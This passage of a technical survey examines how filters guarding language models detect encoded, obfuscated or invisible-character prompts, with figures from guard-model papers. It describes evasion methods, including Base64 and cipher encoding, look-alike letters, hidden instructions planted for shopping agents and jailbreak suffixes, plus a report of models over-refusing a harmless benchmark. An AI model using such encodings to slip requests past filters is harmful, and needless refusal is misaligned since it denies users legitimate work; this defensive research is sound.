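A filter won't necessarily learn the same decoding skills as a language model. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that two openly available guard models blocked almost no hostile prompts written in genuine ciphers. Their method couldn't determine whether the guards had failed to read the text or had read it and let it pass. They also cite DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that corrected much of this weakness by decoding prompts before classifying them.

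A decoding step usually works like this:

1. Find stretches of text that could be encoded.
2. Try to decode each one.
3. Keep the results that are readable text.
4. Run the filter on the original and on the decoded version.
5. Repeat on the decoded version until nothing changes or the program reaches a limit.

To find possible Base64 spans, the program looks for unbroken runs of the 64 permitted characters, with a length divisible by four and at most two equals signs at the end. It should also allow for the variant in GNU's *basenc* encoding tool that uses - and _ in place of + and / so that the text is safe in web addresses and file names. Some software omits the equals signs, so a strict length rule will miss real spans.

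These rules also match a lot of ordinary writing. The word "gardener" has eight letters, all in the Base64 alphabet. Its first four letters decode to the bytes 81, AA and DD (in hexadecimal). No UTF-8 text can begin with 81, so the program discards the result.

A filter can check that a decoded span is readable by testing whether every byte is a printable ASCII character. Ninety-five of the 256 possible bytes are, so a random byte passes 37% of the time, and *m* random bytes all pass with probability 0.37ᵐ. Three bytes, or four Base64 characters, pass by chance about once in 20 tries, and twelve bytes about once in 150,000, so a minimum length removes most accidental matches. But this test rejects encoded Russian or Chinese, so a filter for many languages needs a better one, such as the probability a small language model assigns to the result.

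Text encoded with an alphabet shift has no special characters or padding to search for, so a filter has to try all 25 shifts and compare how much each result resembles real language. Short words can mislead it, since "jolly" moved back seven places is "cheer", but a whole sentence rarely has two readable versions.

**Inspecting both versions.** A filter needs to check the original text as well as the decoded text, as it does with normalised text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule-based filter for AI systems that use outside tools. The filter undoes seven kinds of encoding, produces four versions of each input, including the original, and checks all four against each of its 93 patterns. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) instead puts the label "DECODED" before the recovered text and passes it to a trained classifier. It needs to decode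 prompts because its embedding model otherwise produces similar embeddings for encoded prompts and harmless ones.

Even if a language model judges the text, a separate program should decode it, because models fill gaps with plausible words. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models analyse malicious scripts, gives them decoding tools and tells them that guessed decodings are unacceptable. A model may mark a result as "suspected" only after a tool has failed.

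**Repeating.** One encoding can sit inside another for ordinary reasons. A website may put a Base64 value in a link, where the equals sign then needs percent-encoding:

```
Received   topic=Z2FyZGVuIHdhbGs%3D
Pass 1     topic=Z2FyZGVuIHdhbGs=
Pass 2     topic=garden walk
Pass 3     no change, so the program stops
```

If text has been encoded more than once, a filter that decodes it only once will inspect a string that is still encoded. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for users, recommends repeated decoding before an agent accepts a task, because the model often recovers the hidden meaning itself.

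Repeated Base64 decoding always ends because each pass shortens the encoded text by a quarter. Even a span of 100,000 characters allows only about 40 passes. Alphabet shifts don't shorten the text, so a program that applied ROT13 on every pass would alternate between two versions forever. A small compressed file can expand into an enormous one. A decoder therefore needs limits on output size and running time as well as on the number of passes.

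A filter also needs a rule for spans it can't fully decode. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a scanner for malicious software packages whose decoding loop sometimes timed out or lacked the right decoder. One package contained Base64 text that was also compressed. The loop skipped it, and a later step shortened the unreadable string before a language model judged the file. The model's maliciousness score rose from 0.3 to 0.9 after the string was shortened. This is only one example, but it suggests that a long unreadable string can distract the model from the code around it.

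### Which forms need a decoder

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows which changes a text scanner can handle without a decoding step. The paper concerns AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets software agents buy things for people and records each purchase with digital signatures. A dishonest merchant could write instructions into the product descriptions an agent reads. Louck, Dvir and Stulman built a defence that includes a text scanner, and they listed the forms of disguised instruction it detects.

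| Form of the text | Does the scanner detect it as it stands? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | Yes | – |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | – |
| Full-width Latin letters | Yes | – |
| HTML entities (numeric codes for characters on web pages) | Yes | – |
| Ordinary prose in six languages other than English | Yes | – |
| Text inside code blocks or web-page comments | Yes | – |
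| An identifier split across several fields | Partly | Reassembling the pieces |
| Base64 | No | A Base64 decoding step |
| Percent-encoding | No | A percent-decoding step |

The two clear failures involve encoded spans. A scanner built to catch altered letters can miss both, so passing a test on look-alike characters is weak evidence that it can handle Base64.

The list gives no detection rates, so "yes" may mean that the scanner caught anything from a few cases to nearly all of them. The list also covers only one scanner, which the researchers treat as a secondary defence. When other language models repeatedly rephrased the instructions to get past it, the scanner missed many of the new versions. The main defence uses checks that don't require interpreting text, such as whether the signed price matches the displayed one.

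Louck and colleagues didn't test combined encodings. For those, they propose decoding until nothing changes and scanning again at every level.

### Keys, hashes and pictures

Plenty of encoded text is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, includes harmless examples such as a request to decode the Base64 for "Hello World" and a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses. A filter that flagged every encoded span would block both.

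Programmers also paste in strings that look encoded and hide no message:

- An access key is usually random, so decoding it gives unreadable bytes.
- A SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that programs use to check that a file hasn't changed, is often written as 64 hexadecimal digits. All of those are valid Base64 characters, and 64 is divisible by four, so the hash fits the Base64 pattern perfectly.
- A picture embedded in a web page may be Base64 too. A 30-kilobyte image takes up 40,000 characters, and its first few bytes identify it as an image.

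The readability check discards nearly all of these. Some login tokens contain readable text, but they needn't cause false alarms if the filter judges the text's content and doesn't count the encoding itself as evidence of harm.

Filters sometimes block harmless encoded text. Base64Bench had to leave out three Claude models because they refused the task or set off classifiers too often, although every key in the test was fake. Changing the first letters of the fake keys so that they looked less like real ones avoided most of the other refusals.

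Checking decoded versions of a text, like checking normalised ones, also gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. The AP2 scanner flagged none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts but six of 50 deliberately difficult texts, among them developer documentation and step-by-step tutorials. Technical text like this often contains encoded spans, so decoding them could add to the false alarms. Putting the decoded words back in their original place, instead of judging them alone, would let a classifier use the context, such as a user only asking what a suspicious link says.

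### What decoding costs

Decoding takes little computation, and most of the added work comes from running the filter again on each decoded version. One copy of the AP2 scanner completed 1,932 scans a second on a laptop processor. If every text needed four scans, it would handle 483 texts a second, which is still fast enough for many services, but four checks by a language model judge could noticeably delay a reply.

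Developers can limit this by decoding only when a candidate span appears. Such spans should be rare in ordinary conversation, but they are common in software. The decoding step in *CASHEWS* had spans to decode in 89.1% of files.

### Schemes that no list contains

A filter can decode only the schemes its developers gave it decoders for. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that checks an agent's outgoing messages for a secret. When the test included encoded messages, the leak rate was 56.7% with no guard and 50.0% with a guard that searched for the plain secret. Adding decoders reduced the leak rate to zero for the encodings the developers had anticipated. The paper calls this improved guard a "tautology at one remove" because it undoes only the encodings its developers wrote it to undo.

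Developers can keep adding decoders for published schemes to a filter, but a prompt can also define its own scheme, for example by assigning a symbol to each letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet alone, so no program can store a decoder for each. Statistical methods can solve many simple substitutions if the text is long enough, but a prompt can define rules of any kind. To cover them all, a filter would have to read the definition and apply it, which takes the same language ability as the main model has.

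How much this matters depends on how well the main model can follow a new scheme. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found that models did better on tasks with consistently swapped words when the swap was reversible. The difference was small but appeared in all six models and all four datasets, and the models' activations also showed signs of decoding. The advantage may well be larger in current models.

Developers only need decoders for schemes their model can read. They can test the model on harmless messages encoded with many published schemes, add decoders for the ones it can read, and repeat the test whenever they replace the model. If a prompt defines its own scheme, they need either a judge that can follow the definition or a check on the model's reply.

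## Flagging altered text by its statistics

A filter that can't decode an altered text may still detect that it isn't ordinary writing. Altered characters change things a program can measure without recovering the wording, such as the number of alphabets in a word or the number of tokens in a sentence. But these measurements don't show what the writer wants, so an unusual result is only weak evidence of harm.

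Suppose someone alters "Our garden opens at noon." by putting a Cyrillic а in "garden", a zero-width space in "opens" and spaces inside "noon". Four simple measurements change:

| Measurement | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0 | 1 |
| Words that mix alphabets | 0 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| Single letters standing alone | 0 of 5 words | 4 of 8 words |
| Edits needed to normalise the text | 0 | 5, in 29 characters |

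A developer can set a threshold for each measurement or train a small classifier on all of them together.

### Counting characters, alphabets and spaces

A program that counts invisible characters needs a list of them, but no single list works for all software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a data file, but that other software may display them differently. The two categories also include tabs and line breaks, so a filter that counted every character in them would flag almost any prompt with two paragraphs.

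Many languages also use invisible characters in ordinary text. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied watermarks made of look-alike and invisible characters in 40 language varieties. In 22 languages, the unmarked text already contained some of the invisible characters they wanted to insert.

The same study tested a Unicode check for mixed alphabets on each stretch of text between spaces. It flagged none of the unmarked English words, and 94.7% of them after a program had made every substitution it could. Swapping only a few letters would trigger the check on far fewer words, though one flagged word might be enough to flag a prompt. The check allows some common mixtures, such as Latin letters with Japanese ones, but not Latin with Greek or Cyrillic. It would therefore flag "β-carotene" and the everyday Russian word "USB-кабель" (USB cable) unless the text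 was first split at hyphens too.

Unusual spaces are a weaker signal because they often get into text unintentionally. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Anyone who pasted such an answer into a new prompt could have pasted the unusual spaces too.

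The last row of the table combines several signals by measuring how much a normaliser has to change. Here it replaces one letter and deletes one zero-width space and three ordinary spaces. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) mentions earlier plagiarism research that compared texts using a normalised Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. This measure suits look-alike letters, which replace one character with another, but not inserted characters, which each shift the rest of the text by a position. A filter for both also needs to count insertions and deletions.

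Flagging every text that normalising changes would be too strict, since even a short table of look-alikes changes some unaltered text.

### Characters per token

Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but not for encoded ones, so encoded text has fewer characters per token. *Broken-Token* illustrates this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens and an alphabet-shifted version into 294, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

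The paper tested this measure on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. A threshold of just under three characters per token separated the encoded prompts from the originals with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. The filter needs almost no extra computation, because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

These accuracy figures leave the false positive rate uncertain. The test had about five encoded prompts for every ordinary one, while in real traffic nearly all prompts are ordinary. An error rate of 0.3% on roughly 122,000 prompts is about 365 mistakes. If all of them were among the 19,816 ordinary prompts, the false positive rate would be 1.8%.

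Small alterations also barely change the average. In the toy example, a Cyrillic а splits "garden" from one token into four, so the word drops from 6 characters per token to 1.5. But three extra tokens in the passage from the speech would lower its average only from 4.8 to 4.7. To find a short encoded span inside a normal prompt, *Broken-Token* applies the same test to a few tokens at a time.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the method has trouble telling them from encoded English. The paper's remedy is to also run GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often splits a Chinese character into fragments. Decoding each fragment separately produces at least one character per fragment, so the combined result is longer than the original text. With English letters and digits, the two lengths match. Comparing the lengths identifies the kind of writing, but the filter would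 still need another test for altered Chinese or Arabic.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, it is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The garden is open" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10.

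A Cyrillic а in "garden" splits the word into the tokens "g", "а", "r" and "den". If these have probabilities of 0.002, 0.00001, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other three tokens keep theirs, the product for all seven tokens is 10⁻¹⁴. The perplexity is the seventh root of 10¹⁴, which is 100, ten times as high as before the letter was changed.

In a longer prompt, averaging removes most of this increase. If the altered sentence is followed by 93 tokens that have a perplexity of 10 on their own, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 11.7. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if any exceeds the threshold. However, a long harmless prompt has many windows, and each could trigger a false alarm.

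### The filters of 2023

Perplexity filters for prompts attracted attention in 2023 as a defence against machine-optimised suffixes, many of which had very high perplexity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters based on five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters let all of those requests through by design and were meant to catch only adversarial suffixes. They caught at least 99% of the suffixes with every model.

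It also flagged ordinary instructions, on average 6.3% of them when it measured whole prompts and 8.9% when it used windows of ten tokens. The rate varied from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model and method. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one ordinary prompt in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Those prompts were often very short, while the attacks were long because each contained a full request plus a suffix. A classifier trained on both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test. It caught none of the 23 attacks written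 by people, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text.

Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying the method on ciphers and Base64 too. *Broken-Token* later did so with three small models. It found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones, but perplexity combined with the number of characters per token did.

### Natural-looking text and false alarms

Perplexity doesn't measure how much an edit changes the meaning of a text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short examples, again scored with GPT-2:

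| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Adding one letter raised the sentence's perplexity far more than reversing its meaning did. It also pushed the perplexity above 1,000, which is about where Alon and Kamfonas found a simple perplexity threshold worked best.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's test of a perplexity filter on emails that an AI assistant might retrieve. The filter detected 68% to 90% of attacks made of machine-optimised gibberish, with false positive rates between 0 and 1%, but did poorly on attacks written in readable language. The false positive rates are for harmless emails, and the paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity and cause more false alarms.

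Later attacks also produced more natural text than those of 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) found that a filter set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out that a fluent attack can match the perplexity of a normal prompt. A windowed filter may still find a spike in perplexity, but harmless text, such as an unusual name, can also cause one.

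Their detector looks for a lasting change instead. It measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about which token comes next, and compares it with the usual level in the developer's own fixed instructions. It then keeps a running total, which in its standard form is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*)

where *z*ᵢ is how far the entropy at token *i* lies above the usual level, and *k* is a small allowance. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off at 4. A single spike of 3 raises the total to 2.5, and five normal tokens (*z* = 0) bring it back to zero. Four tokens in a row at 1.5 raise it to 4 and set off the alarm.

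A detector like this might tolerate a few scattered typos and still flag a long altered passage, but this is a guess because Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed it for fluent suffixes, not altered spelling.

### Invisible characters in phishing email

In September 2026, Microsoft described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters to break up words without changing how they looked (Microsoft, 2026). The account concerns email filters rather than filters for chatbot prompts, but the idea is the same.

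The characters came from Unicode's tag block, an invisible copy of the ASCII characters originally meant for marking the language of a text. AI security researchers knew the block as a way to hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to an AI model. The senders of the phishing emails put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word might miss it. The emails contained no hidden instructions for an AI model.

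Microsoft's researchers found the campaign with a rule they had written to look for hidden instructions. The first version flagged every tag character, including those in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After they excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from harmless sources, such as email security systems and researchers testing messages.

On 8 February 2026 the rule flagged about 21,000 messages, and the next day it flagged more than 1.3 million. The daily number peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high on weekdays until 15 May, but fell almost to zero at weekends. About 96% of the flagged messages came from the campaign's finance-themed senders. The rule's flags went from mostly wrong to mostly right because hostile messages had become so much more common.

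Over 99% of the messages also triggered other Microsoft protections that didn't depend on the invisible characters, such as sender-reputation checks and trained classifiers. This is Microsoft's figure for its own product, and other email filters may have done worse. Microsoft's system can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, which omits the invisible characters.

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before searching for words, and treating tag characters outside known emojis as a strong warning sign. A filter has to record the warning before it cleans the text, because cleaning removes the evidence. This rule would have missed parts of the wider campaign, which started without tag characters and continued after the senders stopped using them.

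### One million prompts

Chatbot developers have to decide what to do with a flagged prompt when most flags are wrong. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are hostile and altered and the other 999,000 are harmless. A filter that flags 90% of the hostile prompts and 1% of the harmless ones produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct.

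The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. A rule that flags tag characters might be that accurate, because those characters have few legitimate uses. The whole-prompt perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues has an average false positive rate of 6.3%, so it would produce about 63,000 false flags per million legitimate prompts.

The table compares three responses, assuming that one in ten harmless users gives up when asked to clarify a prompt, and that the stronger check, perhaps a language model judge, catches 95% of the hostile prompts it receives and rejects 2% of the harmless ones.

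| Response to a flag | Hostile prompts stopped | Harmless prompts lost | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | 900 | 9,990 | None |
| Ask the user | Depends on the answers | 999 | 10,890 questions |
| Send it to a stronger check | 855 | 200 | 10,890 checks |

Blocking makes sense only if harmless prompts almost never show the signal, or if a single missed prompt could do enormous harm. Otherwise the service turns away 11 harmless prompts for every hostile one it stops.

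**Asking the user** works best if the question is specific, such as "Did you mean 'Our garden opens at noon'?" *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes scoring individual tokens in context, which could help locate the part of a prompt to ask about. The user may be hostile, so the system has to filter the new version as well, and a precise question may help a hostile user work out what triggered the filter. If the altered text came from a web page or a file, the user may not know what it was supposed to mean.

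A stronger check looks like the best default for most chat services. It runs on only 1.1% of traffic, and 81% of the prompts it rejects are hostile. But it can't catch the 100 hostile prompts that the first filter missed, and it may catch fewer than 95% of those the filter flagged if altered text makes it less accurate too.

If people review the flags instead, they may stop paying attention when there are 11 false alarms for every real one. Alon and Kamfonas mention this problem, known as alarm fatigue, as a reason to keep false alarms rare.

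### Who gets flagged by mistake

A filter with an average false positive rate of 1% can flag some people much more often than others. Suppose 5% of the harmless prompts come from people whose writing triggers the filter 15% of the time. For the average to be 1%, the rate for everyone else would have to be about 0.26%. About 7,490 of the 9,990 false flags would be on prompts from the first group. If the risk were the same for each of a person's prompts, someone in that group who sent 20 prompts would have a 96% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 5% for other users.

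Multilingual writers are likely to be among those wrongly flagged, since they mix alphabets and may need invisible joining characters. Perplexity checks can also disadvantage them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, found that its method did worse on multilingual text when GPT-2 was the scoring model. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training, which makes its probabilities for other languages less stable. A filter for many languages needs a multilingual scoring model and probably a separate threshold for each language.

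Programmers paste in code, web addresses, access keys and hashes, which can have high perplexity or few characters per token. A filter could recognise common formats and apply different thresholds to them, but it should still inspect any text inside them, because otherwise someone could easily hide a request in a code block.

People who type with difficulty may be the hardest group to protect from false flags. Someone with a tremor may press a key twice, and someone with dyslexia may put letters in the wrong order. Both errors look much like deliberate alterations. These users may also keep their prompts short because typing is tiring, and Alon and Kamfonas found that short phrases with misspellings could have very high perplexity. Taking length into account should help, because their classifier could learn that short prompts with high perplexity were usually harmless. If a prompt is flagged,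 a button to confirm the suggested reading would be better than asking these users to retype it, because typing is the work they find hardest.

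## Training and designing filters that read altered text

A filter that can read an altered prompt can judge the request itself instead of guessing the writer's intentions from odd characters. It can flag a hostile request spelled with a Cyrillic а and let through a harmless one full of typing errors. Developers have tried to give filters this ability by changing the training data, the tokenizer, the model that judges the prompt, and the text that model receives.

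### Training on altered copies

The usual method starts with labelled examples (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 1 for a hostile prompt and 0 for a harmless one. A program picks a change *T* at random, applies it to *x*, and adds the altered copy to the training data with the same label. Training then adjusts the filter to keep the total of

*L*(*s*(*x*), *y*) + *L*(*s*(*T*(*x*)), *y*)

as low as possible over all examples, where *L* measures how far a score is from the label. The label stays fixed because the request is the same. A question about pruning roses is harmless in any spelling.

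This assumes that *T* preserves the meaning, so developers have to check the copies. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first paper on Anthropic's system, describes such a check for its test prompts. The team tried each altered prompt on a model without safety training and dropped those that no longer produced a harmful answer.

A developer who alters hostile training examples needs to alter harmless ones too. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hostile and 1,000 harmless prompts, and alters 500 of the hostile ones but only 50 of the harmless ones. About 91% of the altered prompts are then hostile, so the filter can do well in training by flagging any text with odd characters. In real traffic, where most altered text is harmless, this would mainly produce false alarms. If the developer alters 500 of each, an altered prompt is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, so the filter has to use the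 words to tell them apart.

Even with balanced data, a filter may learn only the alterations in its training examples. After training on enough copies of "gаrden" with a Cyrillic а, it may learn to treat the tokens g, а, r and "den" as it treats "garden". That helps little with "gar den" or "gardne", which have different tokens. Training on a wider variety of alterations should help the filter learn something more general about altered words.

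The best evidence for training filters on altered text comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*. The team translated and paraphrased its training prompts, applied known jailbreak methods, and combined these changes. It also built a test set of 5,681 hostile prompts that used techniques and transformations absent from training. The guarded model refused more than 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the model relying on its own safety training. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally improved detection at a fixed false positive rate.

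These results mix changes to characters with translation and rewording, so they don't show how well a filter trained on look-alike letters would handle other character changes, such as added spaces. The cipher experiments described earlier also showed some transfer from one family of ciphers to others. For ordinary typing errors, training on altered messages recovered only part of the performance a probe had lost.

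### A Polish test of filters trained on clean text

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) measured how well safety classifiers handle altered text without altered copies added to their training data. The researchers labelled more than 7,000 Polish texts, mostly answers written by language models. The test set has 900 of these, with 200 safe texts and 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm. A program then made between one and 20 random edits to each text, including missing Polish diacritics, keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped letters.

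The scores are macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" classes. Scores near 0.438 show almost no skill, because a program that labeled every text unsafe would get that average by scoring 0.875 on the unsafe class and 0 on the safe one.

The first table covers models that the team used as published. The team gave the four GPT models a list of the harm categories but no examples.

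| Model | Clean text | Altered text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.690 | 0.703 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.810 | 0.741 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 | −25.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.792 | −3.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −8.0 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −5.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −4.2 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −9.1 |
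| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 | −8.7 |

The team also trained Llama Guard 3, PLLuM (a Polish version of Llama) and HerBERT (a much smaller Polish relative of BERT). Each model had three rounds of training, with progressively more data. Each cell shows the scores on clean and altered text, followed by the change in points.

| Model | 6,487 Polish examples | Plus 8,029 translated from English | Plus 135,497 from PolyGuard |
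|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.889 → 0.782 (−10.7) | 0.886 → 0.789 (−9.7) | 0.938 → 0.814 (−12.4) |
| PLLuM | 0.815 → 0.721 (−9.4) | 0.891 → 0.794 (−9.7) | 0.929 → 0.748 (−18.1) |
| HerBERT | 0.927 → 0.913 (−1.4) | 0.931 → 0.901 (−3.0) | 0.935 → 0.879 (−5.6) |

HerBERT, the smallest of the three models, handled altered text best. Krasnodębska and colleagues take this as evidence in favor of small models trained on native-language data. But HerBERT did worse on an English translation of the test, where the version trained on the most data scored only 0.638.

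The largest training set improved every model's score on clean text, but it also led to every model's largest drop in score from clean to altered text. HerBERT scored lower on altered text than it had with the smallest set. Perhaps training on the extra examples, which were mostly machine translations, made the models rely on exact spelling. Adding altered copies to the large set would test that explanation, but the team didn't try it.

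GPT-4.1's result is harder to explain. It lost between 25 and 32 points depending on its instructions, while its smaller versions lost far less or gained. The scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether it missed more harmful texts or flagged more safe ones. Scores also fell more on short texts than on long ones, because the number of edits didn't depend on length.

### Pairing hostile and harmless text

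The Chinese company Ant Group designed *SingGuard-NSFA*, the set of guard models for AI agents mentioned earlier, to judge a text by the request it contains instead of by its appearance. The company listed 160 kinds of hostile query, nine of which use encoding or changes to structure, and gave a hostile and a harmless example for each.

The harmless example of missing spaces is "Whatrestaurantsarenearby?", and the harmless example of stray characters inside words is a question about the delivery of order A7B3D. The hostile examples are requests for help with things like cracking a password, altered in the same ways.

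To produce training data, the team had 74 language models write pairs of this kind and instructed them to make each harmless text superficially resemble the hostile text in its pair. Other language models labelled the texts independently, and the team discarded any whose labels disagreed. It also removed test examples that nearly duplicated training examples, since a filter might otherwise score well by memorizing the training data.

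The finished guard can either write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or pass its activations at the last token to five small classifiers, which takes 45 to 57 milliseconds. Each classifier covers one broad area of risk and was trained on at most three negative examples for every hostile one.

The paper reports precision *P* and the true positive rate *R*. With *H* hostile and *B* harmless prompts in a test, the false positive rate follows from those figures:

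false positive rate = *R* × (*H* / *B*) × (1/*P* − 1)

The guard correctly flags *R* × *H* prompts, and dividing that by *P* gives the total number of flags. The number of false alarms is the total minus the correct flags. The last column of the table uses this formula for the largest model, with 9 billion parameters.

| Test and method | True positive rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
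| Team's own queries, written reasoning | 98.6% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| Team's own queries, small classifiers | 98.7% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Queries adapted from other teams' tests, written reasoning | 97.6% | 85.8% | 33% |
| Queries adapted from other teams' tests, small classifiers | 98.9% | 84.7% | 37% |

The false positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the team's own test includes many harmless texts written to resemble hostile ones. Still, even 4% would be far too high for a large service that blocked every flagged prompt. The rise to 33% on other teams' material suggests that the guard works best on data like its own training data. The designers also acknowledge that their results may be inflated because they built both the training data and two of the three tests.

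A further experiment shows that F1 can rise even as false alarms increase. The team added its small classifiers to Llama Guard 3 without changing the underlying model. On the team's own queries, F1 rose from 67.7% to 85.2% and the true positive rate rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. The false positive rate, calculated with the same formula, rose from 2.3% to about 23%. The paper presents this as a substantial improvement, which it may be for a system that sends flagged queries to a second check, but not for one that blocks them.

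These scores are reported only for whole tests or whole categories. Encoded and respaced prompts share a broad category with role-play and injected instructions, so the scores don't show performance on altered text alone. The experiments also didn't compare paired training data with unpaired data, so the benefit of pairing is plausible but unmeasured.

### Hardening the tokenizer

Training on altered copies leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so a single wrong letter still gives the filter a different set of tokens. Developers can also change the tokenizer, as Meta did for Llama Prompt Guard 2 to counter added spaces and fragmented tokens. The model card doesn't describe the new design.

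A filter could ignore the spaces in a prompt and look for familiar words in the joined letters, so that "gar den" and "garden" produce the same tokens. It would not distinguish "now here" from "nowhere", but that is usually acceptable in a filter.

The performance figures on the model card are strong but don't measure the tokenizer's contribution. They come from a private test of attacks and harmless text from sources that Meta hadn't used in training.

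| | Caught at 1% false positives (English) | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

Meta credits the large improvement to a new training objective that penalises overconfident scores on harmless prompts. The model card doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, which would require training the same classifier with the old and new tokenizers and testing both on altered text. Meta also warns in the card that people may develop attacks specifically to get past the classifier.

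Prompt Guard 2 did much worse in the SingGuard tests, where it caught only 11.9% of hostile queries. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Most of the SingGuard test categories cover other things, such as requests for malicious code. A filter can read a prompt correctly and still let it through because the request is outside its scope.

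### Filters that read bytes

A byte-level model such as ByT5 has no learned word pieces, so an unusual letter can't disrupt any merges. The table compares how four changes to "garden" affect the input to a byte-level model and to the toy tokenizer from earlier.

| Text | Change to the bytes | Change to the toy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gаrden (Cyrillic а) | One byte becomes two; the other five stay | One token becomes four |
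| gar den | One extra byte | One token becomes three, plus the space |
| garden with a zero-width space | Three extra bytes | One token becomes four |
| Z2FyZGVu (Base64) | All the bytes are different | One token becomes eight |

In the first three rows, a byte-level model receives every unaltered letter as the same byte as before. It still has to combine the letters into a word, but it does this for every word in its training data, so recovering an altered word is routine. Reading bytes gives the model no such advantage with Base64, which leaves none of the original bytes in place.

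In two 2026 studies described earlier, ByT5's bytes and CANINE's single characters held up better on noisy text than most longer tokens, though TokenMonster's English word pieces did better than ByT5's bytes. Neither study tested an input filter, and good results at answering questions or comparing sentences may not carry over to recognising hostile requests.

The main drawback of a byte-level filter is the number of positions it has to process. At 4.8 characters per token, as in the Martin Luther King speech used earlier, it has to process almost five times as many as a filter with GPT-4o's tokenizer. In a standard design, comparing every position with every other then takes about 23 times as much computation (4.8²). The same limit on input length also covers fewer characters in Russian or Chinese, which need more bytes per character. Designs that group bytes before the layers that need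 the most computation can reduce the extra work.

### Using a larger model as judge

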